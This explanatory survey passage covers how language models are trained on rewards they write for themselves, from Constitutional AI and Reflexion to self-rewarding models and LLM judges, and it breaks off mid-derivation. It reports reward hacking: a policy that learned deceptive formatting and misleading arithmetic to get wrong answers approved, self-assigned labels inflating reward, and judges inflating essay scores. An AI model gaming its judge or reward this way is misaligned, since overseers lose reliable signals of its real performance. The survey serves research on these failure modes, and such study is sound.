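# Rewards a language model writes for itself: how self-judged signals are formed, combined with external reward, and checked

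## What a self-written reward is, and how reinforcement learning uses it

A self-written reward is a score based on a language model's written judgement of its own work and used to train that same model. The model attempts a task and writes an assessment of the attempt. A training program turns the assessment into a score ("this step made progress" might become +0.1), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

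The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts rather than from worked examples. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, lists several sources for these scores: human raters, separately trained judge models, fixed rules, reference works, tools such as compilers, and "self-rewarding", in which the model criticises its own output. Self-rewarding is attractive because it costs little and works where nobody has built a checker. The obvious concern is that models tend to score their own output too generously.

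### One shopping trip, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *WebShop*, a simulated online shop that many later experiments use. It holds 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written requests, such as one for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The agent, here a language model that takes actions, can type a search, open a product, pick an option such as a colour, go back, or press Buy.

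The model reads each page and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, which is stored in its weights and changed by training. An episode is one complete attempt, from reading the request to pressing Buy or running out of steps. The episode's trajectory is the record of pages seen and actions taken.

When the agent presses Buy, the shop's program computes a score between 0 and 1. It counts how many requirements the purchase meets, divides by the number of requirements, and lowers the result if the product is the wrong type. The sneaker request has four requirements: waterproof, soft sole, colour and price. A waterproof pair in the right colour at the right price but with hard soles would score 3/4. Yao and colleagues count only a score of 1 as success. The score is an external reward because it comes from a program the model does not control.

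It is also sparse, because it arrives only once, at the end, and is often zero. Many trainers make it even sparser. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task reward that is typically 1 for success and 0 otherwise. On that scale, an agent that found the right sneakers but forgot to select the colour gets the same 0 as one that looked only at the wrong kind of product.

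### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Most of the methods that use self-written rewards for agents train with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A raw score means little until one knows what score to expect. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second model, about as large as the first, to predict that expectation. GRPO does without the second model. The trainer lets the policy attempt the same task several times and takes the group's average as the expectation. Each attempt then gets an advantage:

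advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the advantage is positive, the update makes every token of that attempt (every word or piece of a word the model produced) more likely. If it is negative, the update makes them less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change. To keep training stable, trainers limit how far one update can usefully shift a token's probability and penalize the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. Because the advantage depends on comparison with the other attempts, trainers often sample many attempts per task, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per task.

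Now take four attempts at the sneaker request, all of which fail. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0, no attempt differs from it, and all four advantages are 0. The model learns nothing from four full episodes. (Four successes would teach it equally little.)

Suppose instead that the model rereads its four attempts and scores them 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.21, so the advantages are roughly −0.94, −0.94, +0.47 and +1.41. The update now makes the behavior in the fourth attempt more likely and the behavior in the first two less likely. This improves the policy if the fourth attempt really did get closer to the right purchase, but if it only reads better, an update of the same size pushes the policy the wrong way.

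Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, put the general point in a formula. Let O be the outcome reward, Φ an additional score for how the attempt went, and β the weight on that score, so that R = O + βΦ. Within one group of attempts, the variance of the total reward is

Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

When all attempts fail, or all succeed, O does not vary, so the first and last terms vanish and the model can learn only from Var(Φ). An added signal can therefore help only where it differs between attempts in the same group. If a model gives all four failures 0.7, GRPO subtracts the group mean of 0.7 and no signal remains. The generous scores do no direct damage in this case, but they would misdirect the update if the model were more generous to some attempts than to others.

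The last term matters when some attempts succeed and others fail. Suppose one attempt in four succeeds and the self-written scores are the same as before. If the successful attempt scored 0.7, the covariance is positive and, with β = 1, the variance of the total is 0.38, about double the 0.19 from the outcome alone. If the successful attempt scored 0.2, the covariance is negative and the variance of the total falls to 0.13, because the self-written score offsets part of the difference in outcome reward between attempts.

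When a trainer adds the two rewards before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a small weight β limits the influence of the self-written score only in groups where the external reward also varies. If every attempt in a group fails, the external reward is the same for all of them, so the division cancels β, and weights of 0.1 and 1 give practically the same advantages.

Li and Shi tested their condition with progress signals that a program can verify, not with a model's judgment of itself. On a chain of file-handling tasks, training on the outcome alone produced no update in 65% of rounds. Discarding the uninformative groups and sampling again lowered that to 54%, but required generating 5.6 times as many attempts as training used. Giving credit for verified progress lowered it to 8%. In software repair, the added score was the share of hidden tests that an attempt made pass. All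 156 attempts by a larger model scored zero on it, so it gave no more information than the outcome did. To help, a signal has to distinguish between attempts at the levels of performance the policy reaches.

A written judgement looks most attractive here, since a model can nearly always find some difference between two failures, though that difference may not be real. Li and Shi warn against using learned judges as a source of reward, because a policy under training learns to game them.

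### What the model writes, and what happens to it

The judgement can be as small as one word. At each step, Wang and colleagues prompt the model for a line of reasoning and a label. "Positive" means the step moved clearly closer to the goal or gathered information useful later, "negative" covers wasted steps, reversals and getting stuck, and "neutral" covers everything else. Their program converts these labels to +0.1, −0.1 and 0, respectively. For example, opening the page of a waterproof sneaker might earn a positive label, but opening the same search results for the third time should not.

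A second option is a single score for the whole episode. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues' *RetroAgent* (2026), the model reviews its trajectory and estimates how much of the task it completed, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it finds the right product but fails to buy it, the attempt can still receive some reward.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) splits the judgement into separate checks. A language model first turns the request into a checklist, a judge answers yes or no to each item, and the reward is the fraction of yes answers. The paper's example is a request for a list that has exactly three bullets, names Paris and avoids the word "travel". A response that meets two of these requirements gets 2/3. This formula looks much like WebShop's, but WebShop checks each requirement with a matching program, whereas *Soft-SVeRL* uses a language model. In the self-judging version, that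 model is the one being trained.

Finally, the model can write a lesson, such as "select the colour before pressing Buy", which has no natural numerical value. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for a lesson in the same reflection as the score and a prediction of whether the attempt succeeded. They store the lesson and retrieve it when a similar task comes up. According to Wu's survey, reinforcement learning can use numbers directly, while written critiques carry more information but may need further processing first.

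A self-written signal has two separate uses. It can be placed in the model's context as text, where it steers what the model does next without changing the weights. It can also enter the reward as a number, which changes the weights through training. Wang and colleagues use one signal for both. The model writes an assessment before each action, chooses the action with that assessment in context, and later receives the value of the assessment's label as reward.

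Bad advice can spoil the attempt in which the model reads it, but a bad numerical reward changes the policy for every later attempt. In Wang and colleagues' design, the model can also raise its reward without shopping any better, by writing more positive labels. The same network writes the assessments and chooses the actions, and one GRPO objective trains both. An attempt with many positive labels earns a higher reward, which makes its tokens more likely, including the word "positive".

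Nearly all of the numerical schemes fit one form:

R = R_ext + λ R_self

Here R_ext is the external reward, R_self is the self-written reward, and λ is the weight on R_self (the same role as β above). When λ is zero, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues add the two terms at equal weight, after reducing the model's score by a record of past success on the same task. Wang and colleagues sum the step labels and vary λ between 0 and 1 during training. Dash and colleagues drop R_ext from the policy's reward and rely on the judge's verdicts.

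### Intrinsic reward, and when an added reward is safe

Researchers often call R_self an intrinsic reward, a term that comes from psychology. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2004) explains that extrinsic motivation moves people to act for a specific rewarding outcome, while intrinsic motivation moves them to act because they enjoy the activity itself, as in play or exploration. Barto, Singh and Lewis argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that no hard and fast feature separates the two kinds of reward signal and that they lie on a continuum. In one variant of *RetroAgent*, for example, the model learns whether the attempt succeeded before it writes its score, so the "intrinsic" score already contains external information.

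An intrinsic reward can be computed without any written judgement. Intuitor, introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), rewards self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are, on average, from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The training program calculates this from the probabilities, so the model never assesses its answer. With a 3-billion-parameter model, Intuitor reached 61.2% on a standard mathematics test, against 63.6% for GRPO trained with correct answers. The gains may not last. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three models this way in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, and accuracy rose and then declined in all of them. In two of the runs, self-certainty kept rising while validation accuracy fell to zero.

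Any reward added to the external one, whether or not the model wrote it, can change which behaviour scores best. Adding rewards as guidance is called reward shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when it leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on their paper under the same title, quotes a classic failure in which two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

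Klassen shows why with an example. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If every move forward also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward followed by a step back earns 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 point. An agent that repeats these two steps forever earns more than one that reaches the goal.

The remedy of Ng and colleagues is to give every state s a potential Φ(s) and to pay only for changes in it. (A state is the agent's whole situation. This Φ belongs to a single state, unlike the Φ in Li and Shi's formula, which scores an attempt.) For a move from s to s′, the added reward is

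F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the potential rises by 3 with each step forward, stepping back now loses 3, and the loop costs 2 points, exactly as it did before anyone added a bonus.

Such a reward leaves the best policy unchanged because its terms cancel over an episode. Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. With the potential of the final state set to zero, only −Φ(start) remains, which is the same whatever the agent does. The full proof uses Q*(s, a), the most reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines Q* gives the corresponding equation for the shaped task, so the shaped value is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, the best action stays the same. *Policy invariance under reward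 transformations* also shows the converse, that without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal.

Most self-written rewards are of that other kind. A model that awards +0.1 for opening a product page doesn't have to subtract 0.1 when it leaves. Episodes in Wang and colleagues' WebShop experiments could last 15 steps. At full weight, 15 steps with positive labels and no purchase would earn 1.5 points, more than the 1.4 points (1 + 0.4) for a correct purchase in four steps, each with a positive label. A model that labels its browsing as progress could therefore repeat the cyclist's circling.

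Rewriting the labels as a proper potential would not help much under GRPO. If the trainer sums the shaping rewards over each episode with the usual discounting, every attempt in the group receives the same −Φ(start), so the signal has zero variance within the group and drops out of the advantage. Li and Shi similarly observe that the 1999 result shows which added signals are safe but gives little guidance on which are useful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is not potential-based and that keeping it indefinitely would pull the policy away from the real task. They leave it out at the start of training, phase it in, and then reduce λ towards zero so that the external reward governs the final policy.

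## 2022 to 2024: written self-criticism moves from advice to reward

In the earliest self-criticism methods, a model drafted an answer, listed its faults and wrote a better draft, without turning the criticism into a score. Researchers then found that models can often fix a fault that has been pointed out, but are much worse at finding faults themselves. By early 2024, several groups were using models' judgments of their own answers as a reward for training.

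### Criticism as advice

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would also help with harmful requests. In their example, a user asks how to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it writes that hacking the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law. Finally, they ask it to rewrite the answer, and it advises against hacking.

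The researchers repeat this cycle, each time drawing a principle at random from a short written list, the "constitution". They then fine-tune a language model on the original requests paired with the final revisions, so that it learns to give the revised answer straight away. The training examples leave out the critiques, which affect the weights only through the revisions. Revisions written after a critique were less harmful than those written without one.

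The second half of *Constitutional AI* already turns a model's judgements into a reward. The model sees two replies to the same request and picks the one that better follows a principle. These choices, together with human labels for helpfulness, are used to train a separate preference model, whose score is the reward for reinforcement learning. The evidence that such choices could be trusted came from a test on 438 pairs of replies, where large models that reasoned in writing before choosing did nearly as well as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human judgements.

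*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses no training. The same model, given three different prompts, writes a draft, writes feedback on it, and revises the draft using that feedback. Earlier drafts and feedback stay in the context, and the process runs for at most four rounds. For example, given a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, the model writes that the loop is slow and recommends the formula N(N+1)/2, which it uses in the next version.

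The gains were large on tasks where quality depends on taste or coverage. With GPT-4, evaluators preferred the refined reply in a dialogue 74.6% of the time and the first draft 25.4%. On writing a sentence with up to 30 given concepts, the score rose from 15 to 45. The content of the feedback also mattered. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. Madaan and colleagues concluded that a model can often give itself useful feedback even when its first attempt is poor.

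### Reflexion and the source of its success signal

A single draft is a simple case. An agent that searches a house for a lamp may take 30 actions before it fails, and then has to work out which of them was the mistake. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built a loop for this:

1. An actor, which is a language model, attempts the task and produces a trajectory.
2. An evaluator scores the trajectory, often with nothing more than pass or fail.
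3. After a failure, a language model reads the trajectory and the score and writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next.
4. The program adds the reflection to a memory, which usually holds the last one to three.
5. The actor starts the task again with the stored reflections in its prompt. The loop ends when the evaluator passes an attempt.

The model's weights never change. Shinn and colleagues call this method "verbal" reinforcement because a sentence in the prompt replaces the weight update used in ordinary reinforcement learning.

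One of their examples comes from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played through text. The agent must examine a mug with a desk lamp. It finds both on desk 1, but takes the mug to desk 2, which has no lamp, and tries twice to switch one on. In its reflection, the agent blames the order of its search, saying it should have looked for the lamp first, and notes that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second trial it goes to desk 1, takes the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds. It still picked up the mug before using the lamp, so its diagnosis was doubtful. The reflection helped by recording the lamp's location, which shows that a retry can succeed even if the reflection is wrong about the cause of the failure.

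The success signal in step 2 came from a different source in each experiment. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles, a program compared the agent's answer with the reference answer after every trial, so the agent received reliable feedback when it was wrong. Reflexion improved accuracy on these questions by 20 percentage points. Agents that retried without reflecting solved none of the questions they had first failed, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gain.

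ALFWorld reports only whether the task is complete, so Shinn and colleagues wrote a rule that makes the agent give up and reflect if it has repeated an action with the same result more than three times or has taken more than 30 actions. With this rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials. They also tried a language model as the evaluator.

For programming, the model wrote up to six tests of its own and an interpreter ran them. On HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, accuracy rose from GPT-4's 80% to 91%. On MBPP, a similar set, it fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. The self-written tests were the likely culprit. Of the programs that passed them on MBPP, 16.3% were wrong, against 1.4% on HumanEval, and a wrong program that passes ends the loop. (These are shares of the approved programs. A false-positive rate in the usual sense would be a share of the wrong ones.)

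Shinn and colleagues then took the loop apart on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Without tests, the model could not detect when a program was already correct and kept editing it until it broke. Without the written reflection, it detected failed programs but did not fix them. Each difference is only four problems, so the sizes are rough estimates.

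Reflexion also failed on WebShop, the simulated shop from the previous section. The agent showed no sign of improvement across 100 shopping requests after four trials, so Shinn and colleagues stopped the run. They report that its reflections were not helpful and suggest that the task needs more varied exploration than the agent attempted. Reflexion did not train the model to reflect better, which later methods do by rewarding a reflection for its effect on the next attempt.

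### The first doubt

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, October 2023) examined intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside feedback. Earlier successes had not clearly separated this case from revision with feedback. On reasoning tasks, models struggled to correct themselves this way, and their answers sometimes got worse.

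The earlier papers already contained evidence that self-criticism can fail without an external check. On mathematics, *Self-Refine* gained nothing with GPT-3.5 and 0.2 points with ChatGPT and GPT-4. ChatGPT's feedback amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an external source indicated that the answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points. In the Rust experiment, reflection without tests did worse than no reflection.

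A model can check whether a sentence contains 30 required concepts by looking for them, but to check a calculation it more or less has to redo it, and it may make the same mistake again. The promising results on dialogue and style were therefore little evidence of how well self-criticism would work on tasks with a correct answer.

### A yes or no becomes the reward

Unreliable verdicts might still be good enough to train on. A wrong verdict can ruin the answer it judges, but training combines thousands of verdicts, so if the judge favours correct answers on average, the updates should on average move the model in the right direction. The danger is systematic error, which training will amplify.

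Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation*, built a method on this hope. Their premise is that judging a text is easier than producing it, just as most people can recognise a good mystery story though few can write one. To test this, they had FLAN-T5 models write sentences using given everyday concepts and then judge whether the sentences fulfilled the task.

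| Model size (parameters) | Sentences that met the task | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 780 million | 27% | 42% |
| 3 billion | 39% | 54% |
| 11 billion | 60% | 66% |

Every model in the table scores higher at judging than at writing, but the comparison overstates how well the models judge, because a judgement here is only a yes or a no. If only 27% of the sentences met the task, a judge that always answered "no" would be right 73% of the time, far above the smallest model's 42%. For the middle model, the same fixed answer would be right 61% of the time, which also beats the model's own score. Only the largest model does better than the best fixed answer, with 66% against 60%. Pang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

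A second test avoids this problem. On 27 difficult reasoning tasks, the model judged its own answers and retried those it judged wrong. Average accuracy rose from 34.9% to 36.7%, so the judgments carried some information, though not much.

The training method, reinforcement learning contemplation, has three steps. First, the model answers a question that has no answer key. A judge then receives the question and the answer with the prompt "Is the answer to the question correct?", and its reply becomes a reward of 0 or 1. (For summaries, the judge gives a score from 1 to 10 instead.) Finally, PPO, the older standard algorithm, updates the model to earn more reward. The judge is a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained cannot raise its reward by making the judge more generous. It can still learn to write answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

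Training the 780-million-parameter model with its own judgments as reward raised its average accuracy on 12 reasoning tasks from 31.23% to 37.09%. This was a little under half the gain from training with the true answers as reward, which raised the average to 43.9%. Taking the most common of 40 answers from the model before this training gave 35.5%, which is most of the improvement from self-judged reward, but this method needs much more computation for every question.

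The gains varied widely by task. On questions about a table of penguins, accuracy nearly doubled, from 15.7% to 29.8%. On judging whether sentences about sports are plausible, it rose only from 53.2% to 53.5%, while training on true answers raised it to 68.8%. When Pang and colleagues trained one model on five tasks and tested it on five others, the average gain was 0.8 points.

A judge that gives a yes-or-no reward based only on the final answer can reward faulty reasoning, as one of their sample outputs shows. The question lists a chicken, a snail, three dogs, a snake and a goat. The trained model counts four dogs, then adds wrongly and gets 7, the correct total. In 2025, researchers returned to training on a model's own verdict alone, with much larger models.

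### Marking the words that earned the reward

A single verdict at the end of a text is a sparse reward, so the model does not learn which words earned it. Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) proposed having a language model mark the text phrase by phrase in *DRLC*. The final version, *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Dense Rewards from Language Model Critic* (2024), renames the method RELC and contains the results below.

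In the paper's main example, the policy is meant to write positive film reviews but produces a sentence that praises a film's breathtaking visuals and complains that the story falls flat. An external sentiment classifier scores the whole sentence −2. A second model, the critic, receives a description of the task, three worked examples, the sentence and, optionally, the external score. It then lists the sentence's positive and negative phrases. A program gives +1 to each token in "breathtaking visuals", −1 to each token in "story falls flat", and 0 to the rest. The external −2 goes to the last token.

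The reward for each token is a weighted sum:

r = α₁ r_ex + α₂ r_in

Here r_ex is the external reward and r_in is the critic's mark. For sentiment, Cao and colleagues set α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0.2, so each praised token adds 0.2 to the reward and each criticised one subtracts 0.2. This is the form R_ext + λ R_self from the previous section, applied token by token. The marks add up, as the step labels on WebShop do, so twenty praised tokens would add 4 points, twice the size of the classifier's penalty in the example.

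Most of the experiments paired a small policy, GPT-2 Large, with GPT-3.5 as a stronger critic. After training on both the critic's rewards and the external reward, the policy continued negative openings positively 59.06% of the time, compared with 54.06% after training on the external reward alone. On the task of avoiding toxic language, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 samples fell from 2.6% to 0.8%.

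The most relevant variant uses the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as both policy and critic. On the toxicity task, training with the external reward alone left 12.53% of prompts with a toxic continuation, and adding the model's own judgments to the reward cut this to 3.68%. The added judgments also sped up learning on sentiment and on summarising online posts. The critic was frozen here too, so its standards did not change as the policy trained.

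When the researchers marked the same proportion of tokens at random, the advantage disappeared, which supports the idea that the marks carry information. Their method also performed better for the same total computation, including the computation needed to run the critic.

These tasks are favourable, however, because toxicity and sentiment often depend on particular words, which a critic can identify without solving a problem. The reward also included an external score throughout, and on the toxicity task the same scoring service supplied both the training reward and the test result. The experiment shows that self-written marks can help a model reach an external target sooner. Cao and colleagues expect difficulty on very hard tasks, where even the best models struggle to give useful feedback on intermediate steps. They also note that a frozen critic's task becomes harder as the policy improves.

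### A judge that changes along with the policy

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University let the judge change during training instead of keeping it frozen. They argued that a fixed judge built from human preferences limits how good a model can become. If the same network answers and judges, training it to follow instructions better might also improve its judging, because judging is a task that requires following instructions.

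They started with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and two datasets. The first contained 3,200 good answers written by people. The second taught the model to judge answers. To build it, the researchers took questions for which people had ranked several answers, had a model write assessments of those answers, and kept the 1,630 assessments whose scores agreed with the human ranking. These examples tied the model's judgments to human opinion before it started to grade itself.

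The judging prompt has the model award up to five points, one at a time. An answer earns a point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for being useful. The fourth is for a clear, direct and well-organised reply, and the fifth for an expert answer with nothing superfluous. The model justifies its score in up to 100 words and then states the total. An early version of the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with this prompt, but on 26.6% with another five-point prompt that offered the scores as descriptions to choose from.

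Each round of training then goes as follows. A separate, fixed model writes new questions. The model in training writes four answers to each and scores every answer three times, and the program averages the scores. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, unless they tie. The training algorithm is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which learns from pairs and needs no reward number during the update. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, it minimises

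−log σ( β [ log π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) − log π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref the probability under a reference copy, β a constant (0.1 here) and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Only the order of the two scores survives, so uniform inflation cancels out here as it does under GRPO.

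Yuan and colleagues ran two such rounds after the initial training on human data:

| Model | Added training data | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Human examples only | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| M2 | 3,964 pairs judged by M1 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| M3 | 6,942 pairs judged by M2 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

In direct comparisons, M2 beat M1 in 55.5% of cases and lost in 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 in 47.7% and lost in 12.5%. The rest were ties. GPT-4 judged these comparisons and those in the table. The researchers also compared answers to 50 questions themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and saw the same trend.

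The model's agreement with human rankings rose without any further human data on judging, which was a new and striking result. The gain was much smaller than the one from the human-ranked examples, though. Those examples had lifted agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training added 3 points.

The last column shows that answers more than doubled in length, which is a reason for caution because judges are known to prefer longer answers. If the model's own judge has even a slight preference for length, picking the best and worst of four answers would pass it on to every round. Yuan and colleagues say that length may explain part of the gain and that they have not yet studied reward hacking in their method.

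Mathematics lagged again, with accuracy on a standard set of school problems falling from 60.27% for M1 to 57.70% for M3. The researchers think the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes earlier self-rewarding methods as weak at mathematics. Its method has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

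A later theoretical paper, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), studies a simplified version in which the reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer, with no written judgement. Training then pushes the ratio between two answers' probabilities towards its square. If training reaches that target exactly, an answer that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely after one round. This helps if the model's most likely answer is usually right, but it also makes the model more certain of a wrong answer that it already rates most likely.

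### Scores that rise while the essays do not improve

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested what Yuan and colleagues had left open. They did no training and started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, a model acting as judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 against written criteria and gave feedback, then the same model, acting as author, rewrote the essay.

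23 paid annotators with a background in the humanities also scored the essays by the same criteria. Three of them read each essay, and none saw two versions of the same essay. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the model's scores and the human scores started close together. The model's scores then climbed well above the human ones, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which both kept rising.

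In one published example, small changes were enough to raise the judge's scores for an essay about leading a school choral speaking team. The original got 5 for detail and 6 for depth. The first rewrite mostly rephrased it, and the scores rose to 8 and 7. For the second, the author touched up the opening paragraph and added two general sentences about trust and collaboration, and both scores rose to 9. In the third round, the author returned the same text unchanged, and the judge gave it 7 for detail and 8 for depth.

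The inflation depended on what the judge had read. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which had not seen the earlier rounds, scored the same essays one at a time and stayed close to the human scores. This is evidence against GPT-3.5 simply being a bad judge of essays. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear when author and judge saw the same number of past rounds, and it grew with longer histories. It was no longer statistically significant when they saw different numbers of rounds, though a sample of 23 essays could miss a moderate gap. GPT-4's inflation was milder, and the human scores recovered in later rounds.

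Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and judge share blind spots because they are the same model, and that they exploit them together. But the separate copy had the same weights, so shared blind spots cannot fully explain the result. It is more certain that a judge should see the work without the conversation that produced it. In many later agent methods, the model writes its assessment in the same context in which it acts, as it did when judging failed here.

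### Putting the value estimate itself into words

All the reward methods above end by squeezing a judgement into a number or a ranking. Another line of work kept the words. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there on, and a standard equation links it to the value of the next state:

V(s) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

where E is the average over what might happen next. *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the number V(s) with a written evaluation of the situation. The addition and the averaging then need counterparts in language. One prompt has a model combine a description of the next move with the written evaluation of the position it leads to, which stands in for the plus sign. Another has it summarise several such texts into one, in place of the average.

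Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, a fuller paper under the same title, that a number measures how good a position is but doesn't explain why. With an explanation, an agent can reason towards better actions instead of having to find them by chance.

In their maze experiment, as with Reflexion's tests, the model's written judgement became dependable once it was based on actual outcomes. GPT-4o-mini had to reach a goal, and rewards closer to zero were better. When it chose moves directly, it averaged −27.29 in one maze and −27.05 in another. When it wrote an evaluation of each possible move before choosing, the first maze improved to −18.33 but the second worsened to −33.57. When the evaluations drew on what happened in eight simulated continuations of three steps each, the results were −11.19 and −12.23.

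Feng and colleagues also trained models to write such evaluations. For Breakthrough, a board game in which pawns race to the far side, a program played out positions and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model summarised what followed. An 8-billion-parameter model then learned to write similar summaries from the position alone. It correctly identified which side was ahead more than 85% of the time, while the best model without this training reached 61%, not far above guessing.

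In noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random, they also trained the player. The large model read the written evaluations of several moves and explained which was best, and the small model learned to imitate that reasoning. The small model's win rate rose from about 0.4 to 0.9, higher than it reached when trained with PPO. But the version trained on language had a much larger model as its teacher, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of using words instead of numbers.

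## May 2025 to January 2026: the model's own verdict as the only reward

In 2025 several groups tried dropping R_ext and training a model only on its own verdicts, hoping to extend training to the many tasks that have no answer key. Like Pang and colleagues a year earlier, they assumed that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A model that solves a problem one time in five might still identify the correct attempt, and training could then make correct attempts more common.

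### Countdown puzzles and integrals

In May 2025, researchers at the company Tufa Labs tried this on Countdown puzzles and integrals, which are both much easier to check than to solve. In a Countdown puzzle, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Making 34 from 4, 6 and 10 takes some searching, but checking that 4 × 6 + 10 = 34 takes one line. Finding an integral can take ingenuity, but you can check a proposed one by differentiating it, which follows fixed rules.

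The researchers used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a 7-billion-parameter open model. They trained one and kept the other frozen as the judge. The copy being trained wrote its final answer between special tags, and the judge saw only the text between them, so a persuasive chain of reasoning could not affect the verdict. That verdict was the only reward. Both tasks also have exact checkers, so the researchers could compare the verdicts with the truth.

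The researchers tried four judging prompts on Countdown. With three of them, the policy learned to get wrong answers approved by using deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. For example, a line such as "4 + 6 × 10 = 34, verified" could win approval if the judge did not redo the sum. Hiding the reasoning did not prevent these exploits, because the policy also controls what goes between the tags. With the fourth prompt, the judge's scores tracked the formal checker's, and training worked about as well as training on the checker itself. GPT-4o, a much larger model, resisted the exploits under various prompts, and the researchers suggested that judges might improve faster than the exploits do.

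However, the researchers could tell the fourth prompt's success from the other three runs only because they had a formal checker for comparison. On a task with no answer key, they would have seen only a rising reward in all four runs.

The judge's error rates on simple integrals were near 10%. Training still helped, raising the model's score on problems from the MIT Integration Bee, an integral-solving competition, to 43%. A version distilled from a DeepSeek model, also trained on its own rewards, did well enough to qualify for the competition. The researchers also had the model write, attempt and mark its own practice problems without outside help.

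### Why a judge that errs can still teach

Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Its false-positive rate is then 10%. Out of 1,000 attempts:

| | Model solves 50% | Model solves 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 450 | 45 |
| Wrong answers approved | 50 | 95 |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 10% | 68% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 50% | 14% |

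The judge is equally good in both columns, but with the weaker model, more than two thirds of the answers the judge rewards are wrong because that model produces so many wrong answers.

It would be natural to expect training to fail in the second column. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show why it need not. What matters is the judge's true-positive rate (the share of correct answers it approves) minus its false-positive rate:

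J = TPR − FPR

Here J is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in both columns. A correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1. When the model solves 5% of tasks, the mean reward is 0.14 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so under GRPO correct answers get an average advantage of +2.19 and wrong ones get −0.12. Wrong answers that the judge accepts become more likely, but the many it rejects become less likely, and the net effect is to make wrong answers less likely.

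For the probability p of a wrong answer, Rad and colleagues derive

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

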